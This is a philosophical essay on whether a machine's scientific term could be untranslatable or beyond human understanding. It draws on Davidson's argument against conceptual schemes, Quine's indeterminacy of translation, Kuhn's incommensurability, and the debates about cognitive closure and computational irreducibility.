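"Fitting" applies to whole sentences and theories. A theory fits experience if the evidence supports it. Since a theory can fit all the evidence so far and still be false, Davidson takes the proposal to be about all possible evidence, past, present and future. A theory that fits all of that, he says, is simply true. "My skin is warm" is true if and only if my skin is warm, and saying that it also fits a fact or an experience adds nothing. An alien scheme would therefore be one that is largely true but untranslatable.

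The last step depends on the work of the logician Alfred Tarski. English speakers find this sentence trivial:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

The left side mentions an English sentence, and the right side uses it to talk about snow. If we had one such statement for every English sentence, they would settle exactly which English sentences are true. Tarski turned this into a requirement, called Convention T, on any theory of truth for a language. For every sentence of the language, the theory must entail a statement of the form "*s* is true if and only if *p*", where *s* is a name or description of the sentence and *p* is the sentence itself if the language is English, or its English translation otherwise. A theory for German, for example, must entail that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

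Tarski's requirement of a translation is essential because it excludes statements that are correct but do not give a sentence's meaning. *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth* (Goldberg 2012) gives the example of a theory on which the Spanish sentence "La nieve es blanca" is true if and only if grass is green. This is correct, since snow is white and grass is green, but "grass is green" does not translate the Spanish sentence.

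Davidson held that Convention T expresses our best understanding of truth. If we can't translate a language, we can't complete a single statement of the form the convention requires. He concluded that we do not understand what it would mean for an untranslatable language to be largely true, so this test fails too.

### Interpreting a speaker from scratch

Partial failure looks easier to make sense of, because we could use the part of a language we can translate to describe the part we can't. To examine it, Davidson considers radical interpretation, which is working out what a speaker means and believes with no prior knowledge of either. We need to know a good deal about what she believes to tell what her sentences mean, but we can't learn her beliefs in any detail until we understand those sentences. He therefore starts with which sentences she holds true and in what circumstances, since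 an interpreter might observe this before knowing what she means or believes.

Ketches and yawls are two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. Suppose you and a friend are watching a ketch sail by, and he says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for the boats you call ketches. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, the second explanation is more plausible. You reinterpret one word so that you can credit him with sensible beliefs.

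You can do this only because you take most of his other beliefs for granted. If he might also be wrong about whether he was looking at a boat, or at the sea, his sentence could mean almost anything. An interpreter who starts with no knowledge of a speaker's language has to assume that the speaker is right about most things, as the interpreter sees them. This assumption is called the principle of charity. The interpreter matches each sentence the speaker holds true with the circumstances in which she holds it true, and makes exceptions for mistakes that are easy to explain. Davidson thinks we have no choice about being charitable in this sense, because without some agreement we could not even identify a disagreement.

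The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) explains that an interpreter uses a remark's causes to work out what it is about. Many things help to cause any remark, such as the light, the speaker's nerves and a passing boat. The interpreter chooses a cause that she also responds to, here the boat, and takes the remark to be about that. Speakers we can interpret this way must largely share our beliefs about the world.

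According to Davidson, when translation partly fails, we never have to conclude that the speaker has different concepts. Suppose a people reject a sentence that we would translate as "The dead cannot hear us." We can keep the translation and say that they disagree with us about the dead, or we can say that they have a different concept of hearing. No general principle or evidence settles which we should say. Davidson did not conclude that everyone shares a single conceptual scheme, because he thought that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same.

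### What an interpreter could do with "K"

The machine chemist publishes in English, but that doesn't show that it means the same things by English words as we do. Davidson imagines a Minister of Scientific Language who orders people to talk about physiological states instead of emotions. A man who obeyed might use the new phrases exactly as he had used the old ones, and mean the same things by them. To be sure what the machine means, the chemists would have to interpret its English as though from scratch.

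Most of this would be easy, because the chemists could match the machine's sentences about thickness, temperature and cracks with what they measure and see. If its figures for a film's thickness were always wrong but always agreed with the film's width, the chemists would conclude that the machine used "thick" for width, as the friend used "yawl" for ketches. If only one figure in a thousand were wrong, they would check the machine's sensor instead.

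The interpreter has trouble applying this method to "Sample 7 is K". She needs to complete the statement "'Sample 7 is K' is true if and only if ...", but she has no response of her own to K materials to match with the machine's. She could fill the gap with the machine's own predictions, such as that sample 7 will survive repeated heating. But then the claim that K materials survive heating would be true by definition, like the claim that bachelors are unmarried, although the machine tests it like any other prediction. She could write that the handheld detector lights up for sample 7. This would sort the samples correctly, but the machine labelled materials K before the detector existed, and its labels would not change if the detector broke. Finally, she could write that sample 7 is K. This is correct, but only because she has borrowed the machine's word, and it would not help a chemist who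 didn't already understand that word.

The interpreter could still learn a lot about the term. Suppose the machine labels a sample K and the sample then shatters in the furnace. If the machine withdraws the label, surviving heat is close to the meaning of "K". If it keeps the label and revises its general claim about K materials, surviving heat is only something that K materials usually do. She can choose between meaning and belief here much as she did with the yawl, although she has no English word for "K".

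The method also assumes that the speaker holds some sentences true. It is hard to say whether a machine does, and Davidson sets a high standard, because he thinks that anyone who asserts something must intend to represent themselves as believing it. But an interpreter could start with a weaker standard. If the machine relies on "Sample 7 is K" when it selects its next experiment, and stops relying on it after a failure, then the sentence plays much of the role that a belief plays in a human chemist's work. If the machine printed "K" and nothing it did later depended on the label, a radical interpreter would have almost no evidence to use.

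"K" is a small case of partial failure, because the chemists can translate nearly everything else in the reports, including most of what the machine claims about K. The first half of the argument, by contrast, concerns a language that is wholly untranslatable.

### No such language, or none we could recognise

The argument seems to show at most that we could not recognise a wholly untranslatable language, not that no such language could exist. *In defence of untranslatability* (Sankey 1990) accuses Davidson of assuming that a concept has content only if we have some test for applying it. We understand the possibility of a planet too far away for any instrument ever to detect, even though we have no test for it. Similarly, if we think of languages as classifying things, we have some idea of what an untranslatable language would do, even if we could never verify that anything was doing it.

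Sankey also denies that we have to translate something before we can recognise it as language. Travellers recognise the local speech without understanding it, and cryptographers recognise a code before they break it. Scholars knew that Linear B was writing for about half a century before Ventris read it. These examples are good evidence that recognition can come before translation, but weaker evidence that we could recognise the language of a very different kind of speaker, because in each of them we already know that the speakers or writers are human. Even knowing this is not always enough. Scholars still disagree about whether the Voynich manuscript, a fifteenth-century book in an unknown script, contains a language.

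Goldberg explains how Davidson, in other writings, moved from the weaker conclusion to the stronger one. Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could find out everything a speaker means, and that "public availability is a constitutive aspect of language". If so, something that no interpreter could understand would not be a language. This is more plausible than a general demand for tests. A planet can exist without anyone being able to detect it, but it's much harder to see how a word could have a meaning that nobody could ever pick up from its use.

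Yet this argument doesn't require the interpreter to be human. Davidson wrote that meaning is what "an adequately equipped person" can learn, so whether someone can learn it depends on their equipment. If a second machine could interpret the first, the first machine's language would be public, even if we couldn't understand it. The premise that meaning is public therefore rules out a language that nobody could understand, but still allows one that no human could understand. Thomas Nagel objected more generally that what we can conceive is no guide to the limits of what exists.

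The step about truth is also open to doubt. Sankey imagines a linguist who has mastered a language called Alien, which she can't translate into English. She notices that its speakers apply a word, "T", to the names of sentences, and that they are willing to call a sentence T exactly when they are willing to assert it. English speakers use "true" in the same way, so she has good reason to regard "T" as the Alien word for "true". If she is right, we can understand truth in a language without translating that language. But the example assumes that a human can learn Alien, so it shows less about a language that nobody could learn.

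People also call sentences true without understanding them. A patient may accept a radiologist's whole report as true although she couldn't explain half of it. After years of correct predictions, the chemists could likewise accept "Sample 7 is K" as true without understanding it. Sankey points out that Davidson needs to allow for this, since Davidson accepts that a few sentences of another language may resist translation, and presumably each is either true or false.

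Sankey also objects that scientific theories seldom fit all the evidence and are often false, so an untranslatable theory need not be true. Charity is therefore a poor guide to theoretical vocabulary. An eighteenth-century chemist could be right about what he saw, weighed and heated, but wrong about nearly everything in his theory of combustion. Likewise, the machine's interpreter should not assume that most of its sentences about K are true just because its sentences about film thickness are.

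Other critics have defended the idea of a conceptual scheme rather than the possibility of an untranslatable language. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that there could be alternative conceptual schemes even if there are no untranslatable languages, and that Davidson's argument equivocates. Goldberg notes that a scheme might relate to the world in some way other than organising it or fitting it. He also asks why Davidson hasn't shown that all speakers share one scheme, since we could contrast the set of all languages with noises that are not language. These criticisms matter to the debate about relativism, but they do little to settle whether a machine's reports could be unintelligible to us, because if every language is translatable, the chemists can translate the machine's whether or not there are alternative schemes.

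### A chain of translators

Davidson considered one way we might get indirect evidence of an untranslatable language. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English because the small differences between each language and the next add up. He replied that we would need to know that a Saturnian was really translating Plutonian. She might tell us so, but we would then have to ask whether we had translated her correctly.

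This is a good reply if our only evidence is what the Saturnian tells us. But suppose the translator in the middle is a machine that reports to us in English. It translates between forty human languages, and bilingual speakers have checked thousands of its translations. It has also translated the signals of a dozen laboratory machines, and people have confirmed the results by experiment. For example, it translated one signal as an instruction to heat a sample to 300 °C, and the machine that received the signal did so. It now reports that it can translate the signals of one more machine, the Plutonian, into a notation of its own, but can put hardly any of them into English. We would have no particular reason to think we had misunderstood its word "translate", because it had used the word correctly thousands of times.

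The translator's record would not settle the matter, because all the earlier checks involved languages that people could at least partly understand, and this time it might be finding patterns in noise. People could test this by asking the translator to order a film exactly 4.2 millimetres thick from the Plutonian machine and measuring what came back. They could also have a second translator, built by a different team, turn the first one's notation back into Plutonian signals. If the Plutonian machine responded to these signals as it had to the originals, the notation would have preserved at least what mattered to the machine's behaviour.

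If the machines passed many such tests, people could not reasonably insist that Plutonian was only noise. But whenever people checked an order for a film, they would also learn how to say one thing in Plutonian. The tests would therefore be evidence of a language that people could partly translate. For the rest, they would have to rely on the translator's testimony, as a patient relies on her radiologist.

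Davidson's reply therefore does not rule out indirect evidence of a language that we mostly cannot translate. It still counts against a language with no point of contact at all. No human or machine could use such a language to order a film, and we would have no more reason to believe in it than in the language of the furnace.

### Too many translations

Quine, whose work gave Davidson the starting point of his method, reached a conclusion about translation that is easy to confuse with untranslatability. *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (Sankey, 1993) compares the two. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "gavagai" might instead refer to a brief stage in a rabbit's life, or to an attached part of a rabbit. The linguist can't decide between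 these by pointing, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of it and at some of its parts. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first need to translate the speaker's word for "same", and she could translate it differently to suit each hypothesis.

Quine concluded that translation is indeterminate. Several manuals for translating a language can fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still be incompatible with one another, and no further fact makes one of them correct. This is a different problem from untranslatability, because it leaves a term with too many good translations rather than none.

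Quine's indeterminacy also differs from an ordinary lack of evidence, because it would remain even after the chemists had seen every sample. When evidence is merely lacking, two phrases may fit every sample that the machine has labelled K so far, but the next sample may rule one of them out. Quine's indeterminacy would do the chemists little harm, since they could sort every material and follow every prediction with either phrase. Davidson accepted that charity often leaves more than one interpretation standing, and Goldberg reports that he did not regard this as a failure to capture anything significant.

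For some time Kuhn cited Quine in support of his own view that every translation involves compromise. Sankey shows that this was a mistake, because a translation can be a compromise only if there is a meaning it fails to capture fully, and Quine denied that there is. Kuhn later separated the two positions in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, where he argued that Quine's reasoning could equally well support the opposite conclusion, that often there is no translation. In his view, Quine avoided this conclusion only by assuming that any language can express whatever another can.

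### Learning a language without translating it

Kuhn came to the subject through old scientific books. Historians keep finding passages in them that make no sense and look like ignorance or superstition. Kuhn found that many of these passages made sense once he discovered that the author had used a few words differently. In Aristotle's physics, for example, the word translated as "motion" covers every change that has a beginning and an end point, including changes of colour as well as place.

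In 1962 Kuhn and Feyerabend began to call theories that differ in this way "incommensurable". They took the word from mathematics, where it describes two lengths, such as the side and the diagonal of a square, that are not both whole multiples of any unit. Two theories are incommensurable if there is no common language into which both can be fully translated. Kindi (2017) recounts in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation* that Kuhn at first recommended translation to scientists who were talking past each other, and only later equated incommensurability with untranslatability.

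Critics thought that the idea of incommensurability refuted itself. Putnam wrote that it was "totally incoherent" to say that Galileo had incommensurable notions and then to describe them at length. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), Kuhn replied that his critics had confused translation with interpretation. In the passage that Sankey quotes, a translator already knows both languages, while an interpreter may know only one and begin with a text that is partly unintelligible. An interpreter who succeeds has learned a new language, but this doesn't show that anyone can translate it into the interpreter's old one.

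The best evidence for this distinction is that children learn a first language when they have no other to translate it into. Sankey adds that bilingual people don't translate in their heads when they talk. So understanding a language can't always consist in translating it, and Davidson needs another reason to think that we can translate whatever we understand.

"Phlogiston" is Kuhn's main example of a term that people can learn but not translate. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. On this theory, a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can absorb no more phlogiston. Joseph Priestley discovered a gas in which candles burn unusually well, and called it "dephlogisticated air". Sankey accepts that this phrase sometimes refers to oxygen. But if we translate it as "oxygen" everywhere, Priestley seems to say that oxygen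 is ordinary air with something taken out, which is not how a modern chemist thinks of it. If we translate "phlogiston" as "what burning things give off", his sentences seem to be about smoke and carbon dioxide.

Kuhn accepted that modern words can describe many of the situations in which these chemists would have applied the term "phlogiston". But Sankey reports that he thought explaining the term also depends on the old uses of "principle" and "element", which modern chemistry has lost. A principle was, roughly, a substance that gave its own character to the bodies containing it, as phlogiston made them inflammable. Students have to learn these terms together before they can use any of them. Historians of chemistry manage this, and can then work out what Priestley would have expected from an experiment he never performed.

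One might object that the last two paragraphs explained "phlogiston" in English. Davidson suspected that scientists on either side of a revolution might be only "words apart", like people who need a dictionary. Sankey answers that Kuhn was comparing the vocabularies of two theories, not two whole languages. English contains both vocabularies, so we can use the rest of English to explain a term that the vocabulary of modern chemistry can't define. This reading makes the thesis coherent but more modest. By 1983 Kuhn held that most of the terms two theories share keep their meanings, and that only a small group of connected terms resists translation. McDowell (2025) argues that the thesis was local from the beginning and that Kuhn never weakened it.

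On this reading Kuhn and Davidson hold similar views, since Davidson agreed that local failures of translation make sense when the rest of the translation succeeds. They differ over what such a failure shows. Davidson thought we may always call it a difference of belief, while Kuhn thought some sentences can't be stated in the other vocabulary, so nobody who has only that vocabulary could believe or deny them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* describes this as Kuhn's later emphasis on ineffability, the idea that the sentences of a new theory are nonsense in the old vocabulary.

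Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, tried to explain why people can't simply add the missing words to their own language. For Ptolemy, the planets travelled around the Earth and included the Sun and the Moon. For Copernicus, they travelled around the Sun and included the Earth. The two groups overlap, because both include Mars and Jupiter, but neither includes all of the other. Kuhn proposed a no-overlap principle, which states that two terms for kinds of thing in one language may not overlap unless one kind includes the other. No dog is also a cat, for instance. An astronomer can learn both uses of "planet", but she becomes bilingual and has to remember which language she is speaking.

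As stated, the principle is too strong. "Polymer" and "conductor" are both terms for kinds, and some polymers conduct electricity, yet chemists use the two words together without confusion. The principle is more plausible for rival terms that classify the same things for the same purpose, as the two uses of "planet" do. "K" seems more like "conductor", since it isn't a rival to words such as "glass" and "polymer". If chemists could learn it, they could add it to their vocabulary without giving anything up, and it would then threaten translation less than "phlogiston" does. Translation would be harder if the machine also did not use "glass", "alloy" or "polymer" and sorted all materials into kinds that cut across ours.

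People who learn a term from examples can also understand it differently without noticing. In Kuhn's account, physics students learn "force", "mass" and "weight" together with Newton's laws, and can do so in more than one way. Some students learn what mass is from the second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and then discover the law of gravity by observation. Others could learn what mass is from the law of gravity and then discover the second law. The two groups would apply the words to the same things and agree about every ordinary experiment. But if astronomers found that the Moon's orbit did not match the theory, the first group would consider changing the law of gravity and would treat the second law as fixed by the meaning of "mass", while the second group would do the reverse.

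The same could happen with students who learned "K" from ten thousand labelled samples. They might match the machine on every sample anyone had tried and still label a new kind of material differently, because the machine had learned the term in a different way. Matching labels would be good but not conclusive evidence that the students had learned the machine's term.

Kuhn believed that, with enough imagination and effort, a speaker of one language can understand anything that can be said in another. His evidence came from languages that humans had invented and taught to one another. Priestley's readers, however confused, had the same kind of senses and memory as Priestley. In 1990 Kuhn suggested that a conceptual scheme is a way in which some "mental module" operates, and that it comes before any beliefs and limits which beliefs are possible. He suggested that animals have such modules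 too. If that is right, a machine with a very different module might use terms that no amount of training could teach a human. Kuhn did not draw this conclusion, but his distinction between learning and translating allows for it.

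## Limits on what human minds can grasp

Kuhn suggested that another kind of mind might use terms no human could learn. This could happen even if the machine chemist shared all our practices of weighing, heating and predicting, because the concept "K" could still be too hard for a human brain. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether anything could be too hard for us to grasp, mostly without machines in mind.

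### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In chapter 6 of *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argued that reality may extend beyond anything we can conceive. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) reconstructs his target as the thesis that whatever exists must be something we could possibly conceive. "Possibly" includes what we could learn to conceive. For example, someone who has never seen snow may be unable to think of snow falling, but he could learn to. "We" means people whose mental faculties are not dramatically better or worse than Nagel's. The thesis therefore rules out only things that it would take a far better mind to conceive.

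Nagel considers people whose mental age stays at nine all their lives. They cannot grasp many truths that the rest of us can, such as Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. There could also be minds that surpass ours as ours surpass theirs, and they might grasp truths that we never could. Maxwell's equations would have held even if nobody had ever had a mental age above nine, so there may be truths beyond us even if no superior minds exist.

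In 2013 a reader of the website AskPhilosophers objected that real nine-year-olds are very smart and lack only time and information, so with the same brain and unlimited years of study they might understand the equations. Maitzen (2013) replied that a brain with a finite capacity to store information and calculate presumably also has a finite capacity to understand. He thought we clearly can't understand anything *completely*, since nobody could state even his car's exact mass without rounding. He was less sure whether there are things we can't understand at all.

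The reader may be right about real children, but Nagel's people have a *permanent* mental age of nine. If years of study taught them to use Maxwell's equations, they would no longer fit that description. Nagel's example therefore shows that such a limit is conceivable, but it isn't evidence that we have one.

Nagel uses the example against Davidson, who held that we can't understand truth, as applied to language, apart from translation. Nagel reads this as a linguistic form of the conceivability thesis, on which general ideas such as "exists" and "is true" can't extend further than our more specific ideas of what might exist or be true. But one of the nine-year-olds could correctly say, "Some things are true that none of us will ever understand," even though he could never give an example of one.

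Edward's first criticism is that Nagel explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond our grasp but never addresses Davidson's reason for departing from that view, which was Tarski's account of truth. Edward compares this to arguing against determinism by explaining why people find it natural to believe in free will. The complaint about the chapter is fair, but it does little to help Davidson, because his step from Tarski's account to translation is open to doubt on other grounds.

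The second criticism matters more for machines. Edward imagines a child who knows how to play chess and watches a player resign. When the child asks why, the players explain that the other side could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they demonstrate on the board. The child can't understand, and tests show that he will never understand such explanations except in simple positions. Yet he has every concept that the explanation uses, including "king", "move" and "checkmate". In a shorter note, *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist*, Edward adds that the child can follow a justification for mate in two moves, but the ones for mate in four are too long for him.

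Davidson could therefore accept that we cannot understand some truths. He could say that our language can express any truth that another language can, but that we would be unable to understand some of the sentences expressing those truths. So Nagel was wrong to infer from Davidson's view of translation that Davidson thought reality had to fit our minds.

The chess child and the nine-year-olds have different difficulties. A player could take the child through the forced mate one variation at a time, and the child might agree with every move without ever seeing why the mate works as a whole. Nobody could take a nine-year-old through Maxwell's equations this way, because a nine-year-old doesn't have the idea of a field.

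### From animal limits to human ones

Nagel relied on imaginary minds, but others have argued from real animals. In his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure". A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if it cannot grasp that property or theory through its ways of forming concepts. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real and not miraculous.

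McGinn illustrates how closure could work with a mind that fits David Hume's theory of ideas, in which every idea is a copy of something the mind has perceived. This mind can think about tables and thunder, but it can't form the concept of an atom because it has never perceived one. It might notice that the behaviour of solids and gases needs explaining, but it could never understand that behaviour, because every correct explanation involves atoms. We don't have Humean minds, but McGinn thinks that the way we form concepts must also follow some principles, and that nothing guarantees they let us solve every problem we can recognise.

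McGinn infers from the differences between rats, monkeys and people that minds, like bodies, are biological products with particular strengths and weaknesses. He admits that this shows only that some things might be beyond human understanding. He then argues that we actually can't understand how consciousness depends on the brain, because introspection acquaints us with our experiences but doesn't reveal how they depend on the brain, and studying the brain won't reveal it either. That argument gives no reason to think that we can't grasp the concepts of chemistry.

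Chomsky (2014) considers it close to a truism that human minds have limits. He distinguishes problems, which fall within our cognitive capacities, from mysteries, which don't. He writes that we are "biological organisms, not angels", and that any biological system that does some things well has a structure that prevents it from doing others. For example, the nervous system of the gut has more nerve cells than the spine and manages digestion without help from the brain, but it can do only what its structure allows.

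Chomsky applies this to science with an idea from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The evidence available to scientists always fits a vast number of hypotheses, too many for anyone to work through. People arrive at good theories because the mind limits them to a narrow range of "admissible hypotheses". The same mental structure that lets us find some theories quickly must therefore make others inaccessible, or so remote that we never reach them in practice. Chomsky thinks this structure also limits the questions we can ask.

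The blog post *Cognitive Capacity* reports an example Chomsky gave in an interview. Rats can learn to run very complicated mazes for a reward, but they cannot learn one that requires turning at each prime-numbered junction (the second, third, fifth and so on). Since people are mammals too, they presumably have similar limits.

It is hard to deny that we have some limits, but being unable to discover a rule is different from being unable to understand it. The rat in the prime-number maze can do neither. A person might never discover the rule by trial and error, but could follow it once someone explained it. Peirce's admissible hypotheses are about what we could think of for ourselves, so a machine might still be able to teach us a theory too remote for us to have reached. Teaching would be useless only for theories that were wholly inaccessible to us, and the comparison with rats doesn't tell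 us whether any part of science is like that.

Chomsky's main historical example, gravity, suggests that a machine's term could describe something mysterious to humans without being hard to learn. Isaac Newton thought it absurd that the Sun could pull on the Earth across empty space, and Gottfried Leibniz and John Locke agreed that this was inconceivable. According to Chomsky, later scientists never solved the problem, but stopped requiring the world itself to be intelligible and settled for intelligible theories of it. He thinks gravity may be a permanent mystery for humans. Yet students learn to use the word "gravity" correctly, and engineers use Newton's law to send probes to other planets.

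The argument from animals may also underestimate how general human intelligence is. A review of Nagel's book in The New York Review of Books gives the example of a man who needs a stone axe. He benefits from noticing that his neighbour's axe, made from a different flint, breaks less easily, but he benefits more if he can respond to such evidence about anything and look for more of it. Natural selection for practical tasks could therefore have produced a general ability to investigate, which later turned out to work for physics.

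### Universal explainers

The strongest version of this reply compares the human mind to a computer. An adding machine can only add, however long it runs. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple universal machine, which can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, suggest taking seriously the possibility that other animals are like adding machines and people are like Turing's universal machine.

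The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", meaning that a person can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand. Another mind might be faster than ours or have a larger memory, but in his view we can make up for that with paper, computers and time. If Deutsch is right, a machine could not surpass our understanding the way we surpass that of dogs, because dogs are not universal explainers and there is no higher level for the machine to reach. He adds that believing in explanations that people could never understand is no better than believing in the supernatural.

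McGinn has a good answer to the last point. Monkeys can't conceive of electrons, but that doesn't make electrons supernatural, and the same would be true of anything we can't conceive of. Deutsch's point about speed and memory is harder to answer, because his opponents must say what else a better mind could have. One possible answer is that a Humean mind would never form the concept of an atom, however much speed and memory we gave it, so at least some conceivable limits are not limits of speed or memory. Deutsch can reply that we are universal explainers and a Humean mind is not, but then he needs a reason for thinking so beyond the fact that people can do what a universal computer does.

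### What tools and other people add

Boudry and colleagues argue less from computers in the abstract than from what people have already done. They object that philosophers such as McGinn and Chomsky, whom they call "mysterians", usually consider a single, unaided brain. Nobody can see ultraviolet light with the naked eye, but physicists study it with instruments that convert it into something visible. Writing, mathematics and computers extend thought in a similar way.

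Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors might have reported that human brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, so humans would never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics. The report would have been wrong, even though human brains have not changed much since. Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims humans can never solve a problem must show that no combination of tools, including tools not yet invented, would bring us any closer to a solution. They expect any limits to resemble a swamp, where progress becomes slower and takes more resources, rather than a wall.

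This is a strong reply to McGinn's claim that one particular problem is beyond us forever. It is weaker evidence that *nothing* is beyond us, because the history of science records only the concepts that people managed to acquire. A machine could give us our first example of a concept that no one has managed to grasp, if it used that concept to make correct predictions. Boudry and colleagues accept that people may never fully comprehend some theories.

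They also distinguish two ways in which part of the world could be closed to us. We lack *representational* access to it if we can't form an accurate theory of it, and *imaginative* access if we have the theory but can't grasp it intuitively. Their example of the second is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Mathematicians can prove that a tesseract has sixteen corners, where a cube has eight, and a great deal more about it, but it is doubtful that any of them can picture one as they picture a cube.

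McGinn's bafflement about consciousness is at most evidence of imaginative closure. Quantum mechanics baffles physicists too, yet its predictions are extremely accurate. People could likewise be able to state, test and teach a machine's theory even if they could not picture what it describes.

### Calculating and understanding

Suppose again that "K" stands for a weighted sum of forty thousand properties, and that the machine gives a chemist the full list of weights. She measures a sample, multiplies each measurement by its weight and adds up the results. At ten seconds per multiplication, this takes her about two weeks of eight-hour days. She then labels the sample correctly, but she may still have no idea what K materials have in common. If the rule were a network with a billion weights, the multiplications for one sample would take over three hundred years without a break, but her position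 would otherwise be much the same.

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching characters, without understanding any Chinese. The example is controversial as an argument about whether computers can think, but it also illustrates the narrower point that a person can carry out a procedure correctly without understanding what it is about, as many people do when they learn long division by rote.

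Boudry and colleagues compare beginners and experts in quantum mechanics, and the comparison shows what the chemist lacks. A beginner has to trust the mathematics and calculate carefully to get even a trivial result. An expert often knows what sort of result to expect before doing the full calculation, and can feel that a conclusion is wrong without being able to say why. By this standard, the chemist would begin to understand K when she could guess a label without adding up the sum, or notice that a label must be wrong. She might also be able to say which change to a sample would reverse its label.

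Deutsch's claim therefore doesn't follow from the fact that people can carry out any computation. With enough paper and time, a clerk could work through the program of a mind that understood K. The clerk wouldn't necessarily understand K, and if anything did, it would more plausibly be the mind whose program he was running. Deutsch himself thinks that people understand things by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses, not by following a program by rote. His argument then depends on whether the range of guesses open to us has a built-in limit. Peirce and Chomsky think it does, and no theorem about computers settles the question.

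The argument of Boudry and colleagues holds up better under the test, because some of their extensions do produce understanding. Newton explained how a planet can orbit the Sun by imagining a cannon on a high mountain. A ball fired fast enough falls towards the Earth but keeps missing it. Once people were used to orbits, Ernest Rutherford could use the solar system to explain the atom, and students who have learned the faults of that picture are better prepared for quantum mechanics. Analogies can build on one another in this way until people have a feel for things they could not have grasped from everyday experience alone.

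Other tools only provide answers. The New York Review of Books asked whether powerful computers could make up for our intellectual limitations, and concluded that their answers would be useful but that "the understanding would not be ours", just as someone who takes a clock to the repair shop doesn't learn how clocks work. The chemists' handheld detector is such a tool. A diagram with all the K materials on one side of a line would be more like Newton's cannon, if the chemists could understand the axes.

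Working together can also help people understand something, but only if its parts make sense separately. Boudry and colleagues point out that probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson particle in 2012, but that the scientific community does. This seems right, because each specialist understands her own part and can tell the others what they need to know about it. But if four hundred chemists divided the calculation of K, each taking a hundred properties, they could add their subtotals and get the right label, yet neither the individual chemists nor the group could explain what any subtotal means.

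One of McGinn's ideas suggests that machine concepts may be less alien than his examples. Boudry and colleagues report his conjecture that humans understand things by analysing them into simple elements and the laws by which these combine. He thinks consciousness can't be understood this way. But an artificial neural network consists entirely of simple elements that combine by exact laws. If the conjecture is correct, the rule by which the network applies "K" is the kind of thing our minds can grasp, and the obstacle is the number of elements.

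### When there is no shortcut

Sometimes even a much better mind could not replace a long calculation with a short explanation. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is, in effect, to carry out every step. His favourite examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule.

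A row of white cells starts with a single black cell in the middle. At each step, a cell turns or stays black if it or either of its neighbours was black. The black region grows by one cell on each side at every step, so after *n* steps there are 2*n* + 1 black cells. This process is reducible, meaning that we can calculate its result without running the automaton. After a million steps, there will be 2,000,001 black cells.

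Wolfram's "rule 30" is hardly more complicated. To find a cell's next colour, look at the cell itself and the neighbour on its right. If both are white, the cell takes the colour of its left neighbour. If at least one is black, it takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the first four rows are:

| Step | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 0 0 1 |
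| 3 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 |

Each row is centred under the one before. The middle cell goes black, black, white, black, and its later colours look random. A child could work out the next row, but the only general method Wolfram knew for finding the middle cell's colour after a million steps was to work through all the steps.

Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that natural processes, human brains and computers, including those running AI, all carry out computations of at most equivalent sophistication, so none of them can systematically jump ahead of the others. To illustrate this, he trained a neural network with about 800,000 weights on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's behaviour, then gave it the first half of a pattern and had it predict the second. The network was usually right where the behaviour was simple but only vaguely right where it was complicated.

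We can't infer much from a network this small about what much larger systems can predict. Wolfram's general principle is also a hypothesis, not a theorem. Computer scientists have proved that some problems can't be solved in fewer than a certain number of steps, but proving this for a particular natural process is much harder. When Wolfram offered a prize in 2019 for settling whether there is a shortcut for computing the middle cell of rule 30, nobody had proved it either way.

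If a process is irreducible, however, the machine has no understanding of it that we lack. Suppose the machine chemist predicts that a film will crack on its nine-hundredth heating, and knows this only because it simulated every heating in turn. It can do in a second what would take us a lifetime, but if we asked why the film cracks, an accurate answer would be the whole simulation, in terms we already know.

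A foreign concept is more likely to come from what Wolfram calls "pockets" of reducibility, regularities that allow someone to predict part of an irreducible process without running all of it. He holds that every such process contains pockets and that science mostly consists of finding them. Our brains learn from sights and sounds, while a network can learn directly from millions of molecules, so it may find pockets that we have missed. He suspects that networks that predict protein shapes already have. "K" could be a regularity of this sort. Wolfram thinks some picture would quite likely make such a regularity obvious to us, but he sees many ways for this to fail. For instance, the regularity might show up only in three-dimensional volumes, which people have trouble telling apart, as they do with fluffy clouds.

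### Which kind of unintelligibility each argument supports

If Nagel and McGinn are right, there may be concepts that humans cannot learn, and humans would normally be unable to translate terms for them. Chomsky's argument supports the same conclusion for hypotheses that are wholly inaccessible to humans. For hypotheses that are remote but accessible, it supports only the weaker conclusion that a machine might use terms humans could not translate until the machine taught them.

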